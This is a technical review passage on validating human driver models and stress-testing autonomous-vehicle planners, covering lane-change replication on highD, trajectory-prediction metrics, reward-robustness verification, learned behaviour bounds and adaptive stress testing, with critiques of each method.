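Siebinga and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with choosing the data. They prefer recordings from drones or fixed cameras to recordings from instrumented cars, whose drivers know they are being watched. The engineer then extracts every example of the manoeuvre the planner must handle, such as all lane changes or unprotected left turns. Picking scenes by hand, or keeping only vehicles above a certain speed, would remove the variety that the test needs.

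The next step is to place the model in each recorded scene and check which manoeuvre it performs (its "tactical behaviour"). The categories of manoeuvre must not overlap and must cover everything the model might do, including things no recorded driver did, such as crashing.

For the runs with a plausible manoeuvre, the engineer then checks how the model carries it out, or its operational behaviour. Research on human drivers supplies the measures. Two common ones for following and changing lanes are the time to collision and the time gap:

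$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{behind}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}, \qquad t_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{behind}}}$$

When the robot moves into the left-hand lane 10 metres ahead of the woman, she is travelling 5 metres per second faster than it is, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. Her time gap is a third of a second. Researchers often use the inverse of the time to collision, which is zero when the speeds match and rises as the danger increases.

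The check compares manoeuvres before margins because the right measure of margin depends on the manoeuvre. For example, a margin averaged over drivers who follow and drivers who overtake would describe neither group.

### A replicated driver model in 5,581 lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues tried the procedure on a copy of the driver model from Sadigh's interaction-aware planner. The model's reward covers speed, lane-keeping, road edges and other vehicles. The term for other vehicles is a bell-shaped penalty around each one, and its size is the same for every driver.

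The data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The researchers extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward has no term for that rule.

The local quadratic method, used to fit separate weights to each lane change, failed on 2,302 of them. In 97% of the failures, the optimiser appeared to be moving towards weights that rewarded the driver for departing from her desired speed. With such weights, the reward curves upwards and the method breaks down.

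That left 3,279 simulated drivers, or agents. The researchers put each one back into the scene that had supplied its weights and gave it perfect knowledge of how the surrounding vehicles would move. Every recorded driver had changed lane without crashing. Of the agents, 1,318 (40.2%) changed lane, 875 (26.7%) collided with another vehicle, 593 (18.1%) stayed behind the car ahead and 493 (15.0%) left the road. An agent that changed lane and then hit something counted as a collision, so more than 40.2% may have begun the right manoeuvre. But if the failed fits are included, only 24% of the original lane changes produced an agent that changed lane successfully.

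The agents that changed lanes left smaller margins than human drivers. At the moment of crossing, the average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for the agents (about 2.1 seconds to collision) and 0.19 for the humans (about 5.3 seconds). The average time gap was 0.85 seconds for the agents and 1.05 for the humans. These differences are statistically clear but modest compared with the variation between runs. Agents that stayed in their lane tailgated instead of drifting back and forth around a comfortable gap, as human drivers do.

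If the model predicts that other drivers will accept smaller margins than they do, a planner using it will make the car too cautious. If the model predicts that a driver will stay in her lane when she is about to leave it, the car may accelerate into the space she is moving into.

### How careful driving produced careless agents

The researchers replayed a random selection of runs and found that many collisions had the same cause. A human driver had moved left into a gap near another vehicle, which put her inside that vehicle's penalty zone. The fit could not shrink the zone, so it could explain her move only with a low weight on avoiding collisions. The agent with that weight still had nothing to gain from moving left, because entering the zone was still penalised. It stayed in its lane, caught up with the vehicle ahead and hit it, because the low weight gave it little reason to brake.

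Fitting the weights to real behaviour made the model worse, because it turned ordinary overtaking into a sign that the driver didn't much mind crashing. Siebinga and colleagues point out that with hand-picked weights, the same flawed feature would probably only have caused a mistimed lane change.

They recommend replacing the distance penalty with one based on time to collision. Huang and colleagues already used time gaps in their risk features, but the distance errors they reported don't show whether their model avoids this problem.

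Parts of the test may have been unfair to the model. The agents planned five steps ahead, as in the earlier work, but at the dataset's 25 frames per second this is only 0.2 seconds. A car at the average speed covers about 6 metres in that time, so an agent could not work out that changing lane now would save it from braking several seconds later. Each fit also used a single trajectory, and the desired speed was the highest speed recorded for that driver. A driver who reached that speed only briefly would seem to avoid it for the rest of the recording, which may be why so many fits failed. The fit also treated drivers as choosing their velocity directly, while the agents in the test chose accelerations.

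Siebinga and colleagues argue that more demonstrations would improve the model's weights but not fix its features. This is convincing for the collision penalty, but they didn't test a longer horizon, which might have led many of the agents that never changed lane to do so. The study is good evidence that a driver model can support an impressive demonstration and still fail on ordinary traffic. It is weaker evidence about reward-based driver models in general, and Siebinga and colleagues say that a model with different features needs its own validation.

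### What average distance error misses

Most research on trajectory prediction reports the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted position $\hat{x}_t$ and the recorded position $x_t$ over $T$ moments:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|$$

A model that wrongly predicts a crash can have a lower average error than one that correctly predicts none. Suppose a driver passes a lorry with half a metre to spare, and two models predict her position over the next five seconds. The first is exactly right for four seconds but places her 0.6 metres too close to the lorry for the other second, so it predicts a crash. Its average error is 0.12 metres. The second predicts the correct path but a speed 1 metre per second too low, which gives an average error of 2.5 metres, about twenty times larger.

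When a model outputs several possible trajectories, evaluations usually score only the one closest to what actually happened. A model that outputs six trajectories then gets full credit if one is accurate, even if it gave that one a probability of 1%. A planner that uses the model has to act before anyone can tell which trajectory is closest.

Likelihood deals with this by measuring the probability that the model gave to what really happened. In the earlier near-miss example, the model gave a 30% chance that the driver would keep her speed under reward A and a 0.3% chance under reward B. If she keeps her speed, the penalty $-\log P$ is 1.2 for reward A and 5.8 for reward B. Confident mistakes therefore get large penalties, but a mistake about a distant car counts as much as one about the car alongside.

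Another option is to test for particular behaviours. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) identified patterns in recordings of American highway traffic, then looked for them in the predictions of three machine-learned models. The models reproduced the tendency for the car ahead to pass the merging point first. They were poor at reproducing courtesy lane changes, in which a driver moves over to make room for someone else. This is a serious weakness for an interaction-aware planner, and the root-mean-square error, which is similar to average displacement error, did not reveal it.

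*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists other measures of this kind, including how often drivers accept a gap when merging, how often they yield at unprotected turns and how their time headways are distributed.

Distance error also means something different when a model drives a simulated car for a while, because the car ends up in a different situation from the recorded one. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) therefore treats it as a measure of similarity to human driving rather than accuracy. The paper mainly uses a realism score that compares distributions of behaviour, and reports collisions and road departures separately.

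### Whether better predictions make a better driver

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors, from a constant-speed model to large neural networks, with two planners in a traffic simulator. The driving score combined safety, efficiency and comfort. A predictor's average error on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with that score for either planner.

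The correlation became strong when the researchers measured the error during the simulated drives, where other vehicles responded to the car. They calculated that this change accounted for 77% of the original discrepancy with the simpler planner and 70% with the more sophisticated one. The reason is that a fixed dataset doesn't capture how a predictor influences the car's actions, which change how other vehicles respond and so which situations the predictor has to handle.

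Computing time also affected the driving score. When the sophisticated planner had to run in real time, it scored 0.75 with the constant-speed predictor and 0.62 with a neural network that took 24 times as long to run. With thirty times as much time to plan, the two predictors led to almost the same score. The road users were simulated, so these results depend on how realistic the simulator's own human model is.

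In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded traffic, so other road users did not react to the car. They chose 50 scenes in which vehicles or pedestrians had to interact. One planner used only the most probable prediction, while the other prepared for several. Cutting one prediction network's size by 86% raised its average error from 0.60 to 0.64 metres. Yet with the planner that prepared for several predictions, collisions fell from four scenes to one (8% to 2%). That is too few scenes to show that the smaller network is safer, but it suggests that a few centimetres of accuracy make little difference.

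Both planners also received the true future motion of everyone else. The single-prediction planner still collided in 12% of the scenes, and no improvement to the human model could have prevented those collisions. The planner that prepared for several outcomes collided in 2%.

Bouzidi and colleagues found that predictions that changed abruptly from one moment to the next made the single-prediction planner drive badly, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the consistency of predictions and driving performance. The studies used different planners, which may explain the difference.

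A similar pattern appears in systems that plan their own path with one large network. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), distance error had no significant correlation with driving performance. A score that rates the planned driving, still without letting other vehicles react, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight systems. So tests on recordings can be informative if they measure something that matters for driving. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a test of this kind for predictors, which weights accuracy and variety according to the scenario.

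### A close statistical match that crashes

Human models can also serve as simulated training partners for robots that learn by trial and error. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models that behave most like people also make the best partners. They studied highway driving and a task in which a robot takes an object from a person's hand.

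Three of the eight driving models combined a standard car-following formula with a rule for changing lanes, three were neural networks fitted to highD, and two accelerated at random. Of the six handover models, two described hand movement geometrically, one replayed variations on recorded movements, and three were networks that reacted to the robot's hand.

One measure of realism was the average KL divergence between human and model behaviour on four hand-chosen features: speed, acceleration, distance to the vehicle ahead and relative speed.

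| Driving model | Average KL divergence from human data | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps car-following formula | 0.23 | 0% |
| Krauß car-following formula | 0.29 | 0% |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.31 | 0.06% |
| Simple network (behaviour cloning) | 0.03 | 63% |
| Network that outputs a probability distribution | 0.10 | 49% |
| Network with attention to other vehicles | 0.15 | 45% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% |
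| Random accelerations, wider sideways range | 0.06 | 98% |

The simple network matched the human data most closely but crashed in 63% of runs. Even the random drivers matched the data better than any of the rule-based ones. This can happen because the measure pools each feature over all moments and compares the features one at a time, so a model can match how hard and how often people brake while braking at the wrong times.

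To test the models as partners, Jiang and colleagues trained a driving policy with each of the eight, using three random seeds. They then tested every policy with all eight kinds of driver, which they had fitted again to separate recordings. The handover experiment followed the same design with six models. If $R_i$ is the average test reward of the policy trained with model $i$, and a metric rates model $k$ as the most realistic, the metric's regret is

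$$\text{regret} = \frac{\max_i R_i - R_k}{\max_i R_i - \min_i R_i}$$

A regret of 0 means that choosing by the metric gives the best training partner, and a regret of 1 means that it gives the worst. If the best policy scored 25, the worst 15 and the chosen one 20, the regret would be 0.5.

Choosing by average KL divergence gave a regret of 0 on the highway, because the crash-prone simple network was the best partner there, but a regret of 1 in the handover task. Choosing by Fréchet distance, a common measure of how far apart two sets of data are, gave a regret of 1 in every version of the handover test. On the highway, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.85 depending on how the researchers compressed the trajectories before comparing them. Choosing by density, which measures how closely the simulated trajectories cluster around real ones, gave a regret of at most 0.07 in the handover task but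 up to 0.85 on the highway.

Training a policy with the same driver model used in the test did not guarantee the best result either. In tests with the intelligent driver model, the policy trained with that model scored 26.9, and five of the other policies did better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult partners helps a robot cope with more, as long as the partners' behaviour has some structure. Policies trained with the random drivers did poorly.

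The study did not test its robots with real people. In the highway task, five of the eight kinds of test driver were crash-prone, so a high average reward partly measures how well a policy handles reckless drivers, which may favour reckless training partners. The study's "random" selection baseline is the average regret of all the metrics, so beating it doesn't show that a metric is better than chance. Neither objection explains away the main result, since the same metric selected the best training partner in one task and the worst in the other.

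Despite this result, the simple network isn't a good predictor. A planner could hardly drive using predictions that the surrounding cars would crash most of the time.

### How accurate a model has to be

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, argue that engineers should judge a model's accuracy by the safety and performance of the interaction it supports, and by how satisfied people are with that interaction. The more the outcome depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately the model has to capture it. A robot that helps someone make tea needs a good model of how people interpret its movements but can do without a model of how they move their arms. A model of arm movements is essential for a robot that hands over dishes.

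Markkula and Dogar distinguish what a person prefers to do from what she is able to do. If a robot's model of her is slightly wrong, the robot may push her outside her preferred range, which she will find annoying or inefficient. A worse error can leave her with no feasible way to avoid an accident. In the lane change, she might prefer to brake gently over several seconds and could brake hard if necessary, but she cannot react before she has seen the car. Because mistakes in traffic can kill, they hold driver models to a particularly high standard.

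They think a model of simple car following may meet this standard by reproducing only the range of speeds, gaps and decelerations found in real traffic, including the late reactions and hard braking that people occasionally produce. A car that relied on a model without those would not drive defensively enough. Merging probably also requires modelled drivers to have consistent goals, signal their intentions, respond to other drivers' intentions and follow local norms. They present this list as a hypothesis and call for experiments that remove one ability at a time from a model and measure how much the interaction changes.

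Markkula and Dogar accept machine-learned models on the same terms, but warn that researchers can't learn from such a model which aspects of behaviour matter. Until someone has identified those aspects, nobody can tell whether the model is fit for its purpose. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It compared two language models with human drivers in a simplified merging task and found that the models captured meaningful parts of human behaviour, but concluded that they need further validation in richer scenarios.

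Siebinga and colleagues agree that a model can be good enough for a particular controller even if it behaves very differently from real drivers. The engineer has to define the largest acceptable difference and show that the controller remains safe when the model's predictions are wrong by that much. They still want the engineer to validate the model separately and publish the size of its errors, because someone may extend the controller or reuse the model in another one.

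Another reason to do both is that a test of the whole system mixes the planner's errors with the human model's. A cautious planner can mask a bad model until someone makes the planner less cautious. A comparison with recordings tests the human model alone, but it leaves out how people respond to the robot.

### Checks to run on a fitted model

- **Fit the model to each demonstration and count the failures.** If many fits fail, at least one feature probably contradicts how people behave, or a fixed value such as the desired speed is wrong.
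- **Put the model back into the scenes used for fitting and compare manoeuvres.** If it does something different from the person, the reward or the planning horizon is probably unsuitable, and more data of the same kind is unlikely to help.
- **Repeat the comparison with new drivers and new roads.** A model that fails only here has probably learned the peculiarities of its data.
- **Compare the full range of gaps, times to collision and reaction times.** If the averages match but the late reactions are missing, the model is too benign for safety tests.
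- **Let the model drive by itself for several minutes.** Frequent crashes indicate that small errors accumulate, however good its statistical scores are.
- **Collect the cases in which the model gave a 90% chance of yielding, and count how many people yielded.** If it was far fewer than 90%, the model is overconfident, perhaps because it lacks a feature such as attention.
- **Give the planner the true future motion of everyone else.** Any collisions that remain are not due to prediction errors.
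- **Measure how people respond to the robot itself, in a simulator or on a test track.** If the model passed every other check and fails this one, people are probably treating the robot differently from a human driver.

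## Searching for small deviations that cause a crash

Comparing a human model with recordings measures how wrong the model is, but whether an error of that size can cause a crash also depends on the planner. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) start with a reward function fitted to a driver and a limit on how far the driver's true reward may lie from it. They then search for a reward within that limit that would lead the driver to act in a way that makes the robot fail.

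The difference may come from a missing feature, a wrong formula or variation between drivers. A large enough deviation can nearly always cause a failure, so the researchers also want to find the smallest deviation that causes one.

### From rewards to actions

Let $R_H$ be the learned reward and $R_H^\dagger$ the true one. Each scores everything that happens over one planning horizon, given the starting state $x^0$, the robot's plan $u_R$ and the human's actions $u_H$. The error bound $\delta$ limits the difference between them:

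$$|R_H(x^0,u_R,u_H) - R_H^\dagger(x^0,u_R,u_H)| < \delta \quad \text{for all } x^0, u_R, u_H$$

The robot has already used the learned reward to choose its plan, $u_R^*$. The search looks for the human actions that leave the robot with the lowest reward $R_R$, as long as some reward within $\delta$ makes those actions her best choice:

$$\min_{u_H} R_R(x^0,u_R^*,u_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \exists R_H^\dagger:\; |R_H-R_H^\dagger|<\delta,\;\; u_H=\arg\max_{u} R_H^\dagger(x^0,u_R^*,u)$$

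No program can try every possible reward function. Sadigh and her co-authors prove that it doesn't have to, because the condition on rewards is equivalent to a much simpler condition on actions:

$$R_H(x^0,u_R^*,u_H) > R_H^* - 2\delta$$

Here $R_H^*$ is the learned score of the response that the planner predicts. The search only has to consider actions that score within $2\delta$ of $R_H^*$.

To prove this, keep $x^0$ and $u_R^*$ fixed and write $R(u)$ and $R^\dagger(u)$ for the two scores of an action sequence $u$. Let $u^*$ be the best response under the learned reward. Suppose first that $u$ is her best response under some true reward within $\delta$. Then

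$$R(u) > R^\dagger(u)-\delta \ge R^\dagger(u^*)-\delta > R(u^*)-2\delta$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $u$ is best under $R^\dagger$. The factor of two appears because the learned reward may be up to $\delta$ too low for $u$ and up to $\delta$ too high for $u^*$.

For the other direction, suppose $u$ scores above $R_H^*-2\delta$. Construct a reward by adding $\delta$ to the score of $u$ and subtracting $\delta$ from the score of everything else. For any other response $u'$,

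$$R^\dagger(u) = R(u)+\delta > R_H^*-\delta \ge R(u')-\delta = R^\dagger(u')$$

So $u$ is her best response under this reward. The published proof has a small gap, because the constructed reward lies exactly $\delta$ from the learned one and the definition requires a distance less than $\delta$. The theorem still holds, because $u$ scores strictly above the threshold and a slightly smaller shift therefore also works.

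Suppose the car changes lane with a larger gap than before, so that the driver behind will hit it only if she accelerates. The learned reward gives her three possible responses these invented scores:

| Response | Learned score | The search includes it when $\delta$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hold speed | 0.85 | 0.075 |
| Accelerate and crash | 0.72 | 0.14 |

At $\delta = 0.10$, the threshold is $1.00 - 0.20 = 0.80$, so the search includes only yielding and holding speed, and it excludes the crash. At $\delta = 0.15$, the threshold falls to 0.70 and the crash becomes possible. Under the reward constructed in the proof, accelerating would then score 0.87, yielding 0.85 and holding speed 0.70, so she would accelerate.

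The critical value of $\delta$ is always half the difference between the best score overall and the best score among crashes. An engineer can therefore make the system more robust by choosing plans in which every crash scores badly for the other driver.

### Two simulated manoeuvres

Sadigh and colleagues tested the search on a lane change and an intersection, in a simulator with simple vehicle dynamics. Neither manoeuvre led to a collision when the human driver followed the learned reward exactly. In the lane change, a deviation of 0.025 made the encounter riskier, and collisions began at 0.11. At the intersection, collisions began at 0.025. Each search took 0.25 seconds on average on an ordinary processor, so an engineer could repeat it for thousands of starting positions. The theorem uses only the robot's plan, so the search also works if a neural network produced that plan.

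The paper states that the lane change is unsafe for any human model at least 0.11 away from the learned one. That claim is too strong, because the theorem only shows that at least one of those models causes a crash. For example, a true reward that gives every trajectory 1 more than the learned reward does is 1 away from it, but the driver behaves the same way under both.

These thresholds are in the units of the fitted reward. Doubling every weight would double the threshold without changing the driver's best response. A threshold of 0.11 is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the error on the same scale.

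The theorem also assumes that the car's plan stays fixed for a whole horizon. A real car replans after each step and might avoid some of the crashes that the search finds. But a driver could also cause a crash gradually over several horizons, even if no crash is possible within a single horizon.

The intersection results suggest that the search missed some failures. Raising $\delta$ only adds to the actions the search can consider, so the robot's worst-case reward should never rise. The published curve does rise in places, which the researchers attribute to the solver getting stuck in local optima. At each rise, the solver must have missed a worse response that was already available at a smaller $\delta$. The true threshold could therefore be lower than 0.025, and the lane-change threshold could also be too high.

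### Estimating the error from 100 answers

To find out whether the real error is below these thresholds, Sadigh and colleagues used preference queries. Let $\Delta(\xi)$ be the true score of a trajectory $\xi$ minus its learned score. If a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$, then

$$R_H(A)+\Delta_A > R_H(B)+\Delta_B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \chi = \Delta_A-\Delta_B > R_H(B)-R_H(A)$$

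The program can calculate the right-hand side, $r$, before it asks the question, so each answer shows whether one sample of $\chi$ lies above or below a known value. Suppose the learned reward is 0.9 for $A$ and 0.6 for $B$. If the person prefers $B$ anyway, the model must overestimate $A$ relative to $B$ by more than 0.3.

The program sorts the questions by $r$ and estimates the probability that $\chi$ lies below each value. It chooses the probabilities that make the answers most likely, subject to the rule that they can't fall as $r$ rises. Here is an example with five invented answers:

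| Value of $r$ | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer puts $\chi$ | above | below | above | below | below |
| Estimated chance that $\chi < r$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Without the rule, the best estimates would be 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their average.

With more answers, the program needs an efficient way to decide which ones to average. Sadigh and colleagues draw the sorted answers as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for each "above" and a step up for each "below". The path in the example goes right, up, right, up, up. They then take the lower edge of the path's convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the path. In the example, this edge runs from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ to $(2,3)$. The estimated probability for the answers in each straight piece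 is the share of steps in that piece that go up, which gives 0, one half and 1 in the example. Sorting the answers is the slowest part, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of questions.

The theorem still holds if the bound applies only to the errors' difference, meaning that $|\chi|$ is at most $2\delta$ for every pair of trajectories. This version ignores constants added to every score. The researchers choose $\delta$ so that

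$$\Pr(|\chi| > 2\delta) < \epsilon$$

and define $\epsilon$ as the tolerated error, which makes $1-\epsilon$ the confidence level.

After 100 queries, $\delta$ was set to 0.1. At this value the lane change passes, because its threshold is 0.11, but the intersection manoeuvre fails, because its threshold is 0.025.

They then describe this choice as having a "confidence level of $\epsilon = 0.74$", which contradicts their definition. If 0.74 is the confidence level, the error in the difference stays within 0.2 for about 74% of comparisons. If 0.74 is the tolerated error, the confidence level is only 26%. Sadigh's thesis has the same wording, so it doesn't settle which reading is correct.

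The lane change would probably fail a stricter test under either reading. The paper suggests that a normal distribution may fit the errors well. For a normal distribution centred on zero, 95% confidence would require a $\delta$ of about 0.17 under the first reading and 0.59 under the second, both well above 0.11.

### Where the bound is too strict or too lenient

The reward in the second half of the proof has a spike at a single trajectory. A driver with this reward would want to follow one exact path and have no interest in a path a centimetre to the side. No real driver has such a reward, so the search may report crashes that nobody would cause. An engineer could allow only smooth rewards, but the simple $2\delta$ condition would then no longer be equivalent to the original problem.

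The bound may make the search miss crashes caused by distracted drivers. Suppose a fourth response in the example is to look at a phone, brake a second late and hit the car. The learned reward penalises both the collision and the hard braking, and gives this response a score of 0.30. The search would ignore it unless $\delta$ were above 0.35. A small $\delta$ limits the search to responses that score almost as high as the driver's best option under her learned reward, and a driver who hasn't seen the car doesn't respond that well.

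The estimate of $\delta$ also treats the errors for different trajectories as independent, although two clips of a car passing close to a lorry probably share the same error. If the program mostly compares similar clips, these shared errors cancel and the estimate is too small for a comparison between yielding and accelerating. Recovering the distribution of $\Delta$ requires assuming that the error for a single trajectory is symmetrically distributed. An engineer can avoid this assumption by taking $2\delta$ directly from the distribution of $\chi$.

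People have to answer consistently too, but inconsistency is less worrying because the method would treat careless answers as errors in the model, which would tend to make $\delta$ larger and the test stricter. However, people's stated preferences may differ from their behaviour, which could make $\delta$ too small.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes typical comparisons, but the search is for the single worst response, which may lie where the model is least accurate. If the questions are about ordinary driving, $\delta$ could be small even though the model is badly wrong about near-collisions, so a pass is weak evidence of safety.

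### Learning a limit on behaviour

Another approach bounds people's behaviour directly, without considering their rewards. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, argue that a rough limit on another driver's behaviour is often enough. Suppose a car and another driver are both 40 metres from an intersection that is 10 metres wide. At 10 metres per second, the car leaves the intersection after 5 seconds. If the other driver stays below 8 metres per second, she can't reach the intersection before then, so this limit on her speed is enough to rule out a collision there.

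Their method learns such a limit from recordings and from failures found by a search program:

1. The program looks for behaviour by the other driver that breaks the specification. At first she may do anything physically possible.
2. If it finds a failure, it takes important moments from that run as examples of behaviour to exclude.
3. A classifier draws a boundary that keeps every recorded human action inside and as much of the failure-causing behaviour as possible outside. The boundary depends on the situation, such as the gap and the difference in speed.
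4. The program searches again within the boundary, and the process repeats until it finds no failure or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

They applied this to an automated car changing lanes in front of a human driver. The specification required the car to avoid a collision, stay on the road and finish the change in time. They wrote it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about what must happen and when. The recordings came from a database with more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. Because slowing down is always the safer action for the driver behind, the method only had to learn an upper limit on her acceleration.

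Without a learned limit, the search made the driver accelerate and block the lane change. After four rounds of learning, the search found no more failures, and the process took about 30 seconds on average. When the researchers removed the collision-avoidance rule from the car's controller, the search found a crash within the learned limit. The method can therefore reveal a bad controller as well as an unrealistic assumption about the driver.

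The paper calls the controller "verified" after the successful run, but the search program samples at random and can miss failures. By a stricter definition, the paper does not verify the controller. It reports a search that found no failure and provides a limit on human behaviour that someone could use in a proof.

The theorem in the paper is about the limit. If a classifier with $p$ features and a single boundary encloses $N$ independent observations, then

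$$\Pr(\text{miss rate} > \epsilon) \le \sum_{j=0}^{p+2}\binom{N}{j}\epsilon^j(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}$$

where the miss rate is the chance that a new observation from the same source falls outside the boundary. With 8 features and 1,000 observations, there is only about a 1% chance that the miss rate exceeds 2%.

The 2% refers to single moments. If a lane change lasts five seconds and the data contain ten moments per second, each lane change has 50 moments. If these were independent, 64% of lane changes would include at least one moment outside the boundary. Real moments aren't independent, since a driver who is accelerating now will probably still be accelerating a tenth of a second later. This lowers the 64%, but it also means that 1,000 recorded moments contain much less information than the theorem assumes.

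The theorem also holds only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones. If the automated car cuts in more sharply than the drivers in the database, the learned limit may not apply. This problem is more serious because the method deliberately sets the limit to exclude behaviour that would make the controller fail, unless the recordings contain that behaviour.

*Counterexample-Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving* describes a related approach that alternates between falsification and computing reachable sets to produce safety contracts. These contracts serve as requirements for designing a controller. They guarantee safety with respect to probabilistic models of traffic, so they depend on those models being right.

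### Looking for the likeliest crash

Most falsification programs look for the run that breaks the specification by the widest margin. In traffic, this often produces absurd results, because another driver can always swerve into the car at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure.

Their method treats the test as a game against the robot. At each step, the search program chooses everything that would normally be random in the simulator, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. It gains points for causing a failure and loses points for each unlikely choice. A reinforcement learning algorithm plays the game repeatedly and learns which choices lead to a crash while losing the fewest points. The method needs no access to the robot's internal workings, so the same program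 can test very different systems.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied this to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The pedestrian model was simple: on average people walk straight on at a constant speed, with small random changes that don't depend on the car. The score for each step was

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{after a collision}\\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{distance to the pedestrian} & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

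where $M$ measures how far the chosen disturbance lies from the expected one, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies.

The researchers tested the car with one pedestrian near the road, one starting further away, and two walking in opposite directions. The search found a collision each time. In the first and last cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. In the second, the pedestrian walked almost straight on, and the total penalty was only 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 in the other cases. The car was to blame in this case because it did not react to people until they stepped into the road, and the researchers suggested that it should take account of people beyond the kerb.

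The search also needed far fewer simulation steps with a neural network than with a method that builds a tree of possible futures. In two of the three cases, it needed less than 1% as many. The paper claims this for all three, but its own figures give 43% for the second case. For this comparison, the researchers multiplied the tree method's step count by 100 because they considered 100 runs necessary for a reliable result.

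The score above is only a proxy for probability, and it can rank crashes in the wrong order. Suppose one crash requires a single change with $M = 10$, and another requires ten changes with $M = 1$. The score's penalty is 2.4 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Under the pedestrian model's normal distribution, the penalty should be $M^2/2$ per step, which gives 50 and 5, so the second crash is far more likely. An engineer looking for the most likely crash should use the model's actual probabilities where the simulator provides them.

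Adaptive stress testing is closely related to the search over rewards when the driver is noisily rational. If the robot's plan is fixed, the driver's most likely crash is the one with the highest learned score, and that crash also determines the critical $\delta$. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the crash that scored 0.72 in the earlier example is $e^{-0.28}$, or about 0.76, times as likely as yielding. In the simulated lane change, the critical $\delta$ of 0.11 corresponds to a crash about 80% as likely as the predicted response, if the reward keeps the scale on which it was fitted. A planner that assumes the driver always picks the highest-scoring response would take a serious risk in that lane change even if the learned reward were exactly right.

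Adaptive stress testing ranks crashes by the human model's probabilities, so errors in that model distort the ranking. If the model leaves out distracted drivers, the search will rank a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone as extremely unlikely and report other crashes instead. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians respond to the car and vary in how much attention they pay.

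Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tended to return crashes the car couldn't avoid, and to find the same kind repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. The earlier neural network also needed a new search for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, revised it so that it could use what it had learned from similar positions.

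Lee and colleagues also developed a version that compares two systems and looks for the most likely case in which only one fails. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with the system it was meant to replace as the baseline. For a car, the baseline could be the software from before an update. An engineer could then look for crashes that the update introduced, without sorting through those that occur with both.

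An engineer can't work out how often the car will crash from the most likely crash alone, because many less likely crashes may add up to a higher probability. Importance sampling estimates the total. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is distracted. The engineer makes half the simulated drivers distracted, and 100 of the 500 distracted drivers crash. The estimated crash rate from distraction is then $0.001 \times 100/500$, or 2 in 10,000 encounters. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this technique to commercial vehicles. The estimate is proportional to the assumed share of distracted drivers, so if the true share is 1 in 200, the crash rate from distraction is five times higher.

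### Generated road users

Recent work replaces simple pedestrian and driver models with networks trained on traffic. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. The same model plans the car's path and, with different guidance, simulates other drivers who cut in and brake. Of the two planners tested, the one that did better in normal traffic lost more of its performance against these drivers. A high score on an ordinary driving benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of how a planner will cope with rare behaviour.

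The paper checks realism by comparing the generated drivers' speeds, accelerations and jerk with those of normal driving. This rules out impossible manoeuvres, but a close match doesn't show that real people would brake at the moments that cause a crash. The same limitation applies to the random drivers that Jiang and colleagues tested.

Large language models can also suggest what to search for. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts dangerous scenarios as formal requirements. The scenarios include cut-ins, braking by the vehicle ahead, and people crossing the road. To address the problem that Corso and colleagues described, the evaluation of avoidable scenarios counts only departures from the drivable area and collisions that are the planner's fault. A learned planner called Diffusion Planner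 failed in 6% of the avoidable scenarios built from one driving dataset and 13% of those built from another. The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often the planner would fail on the road.

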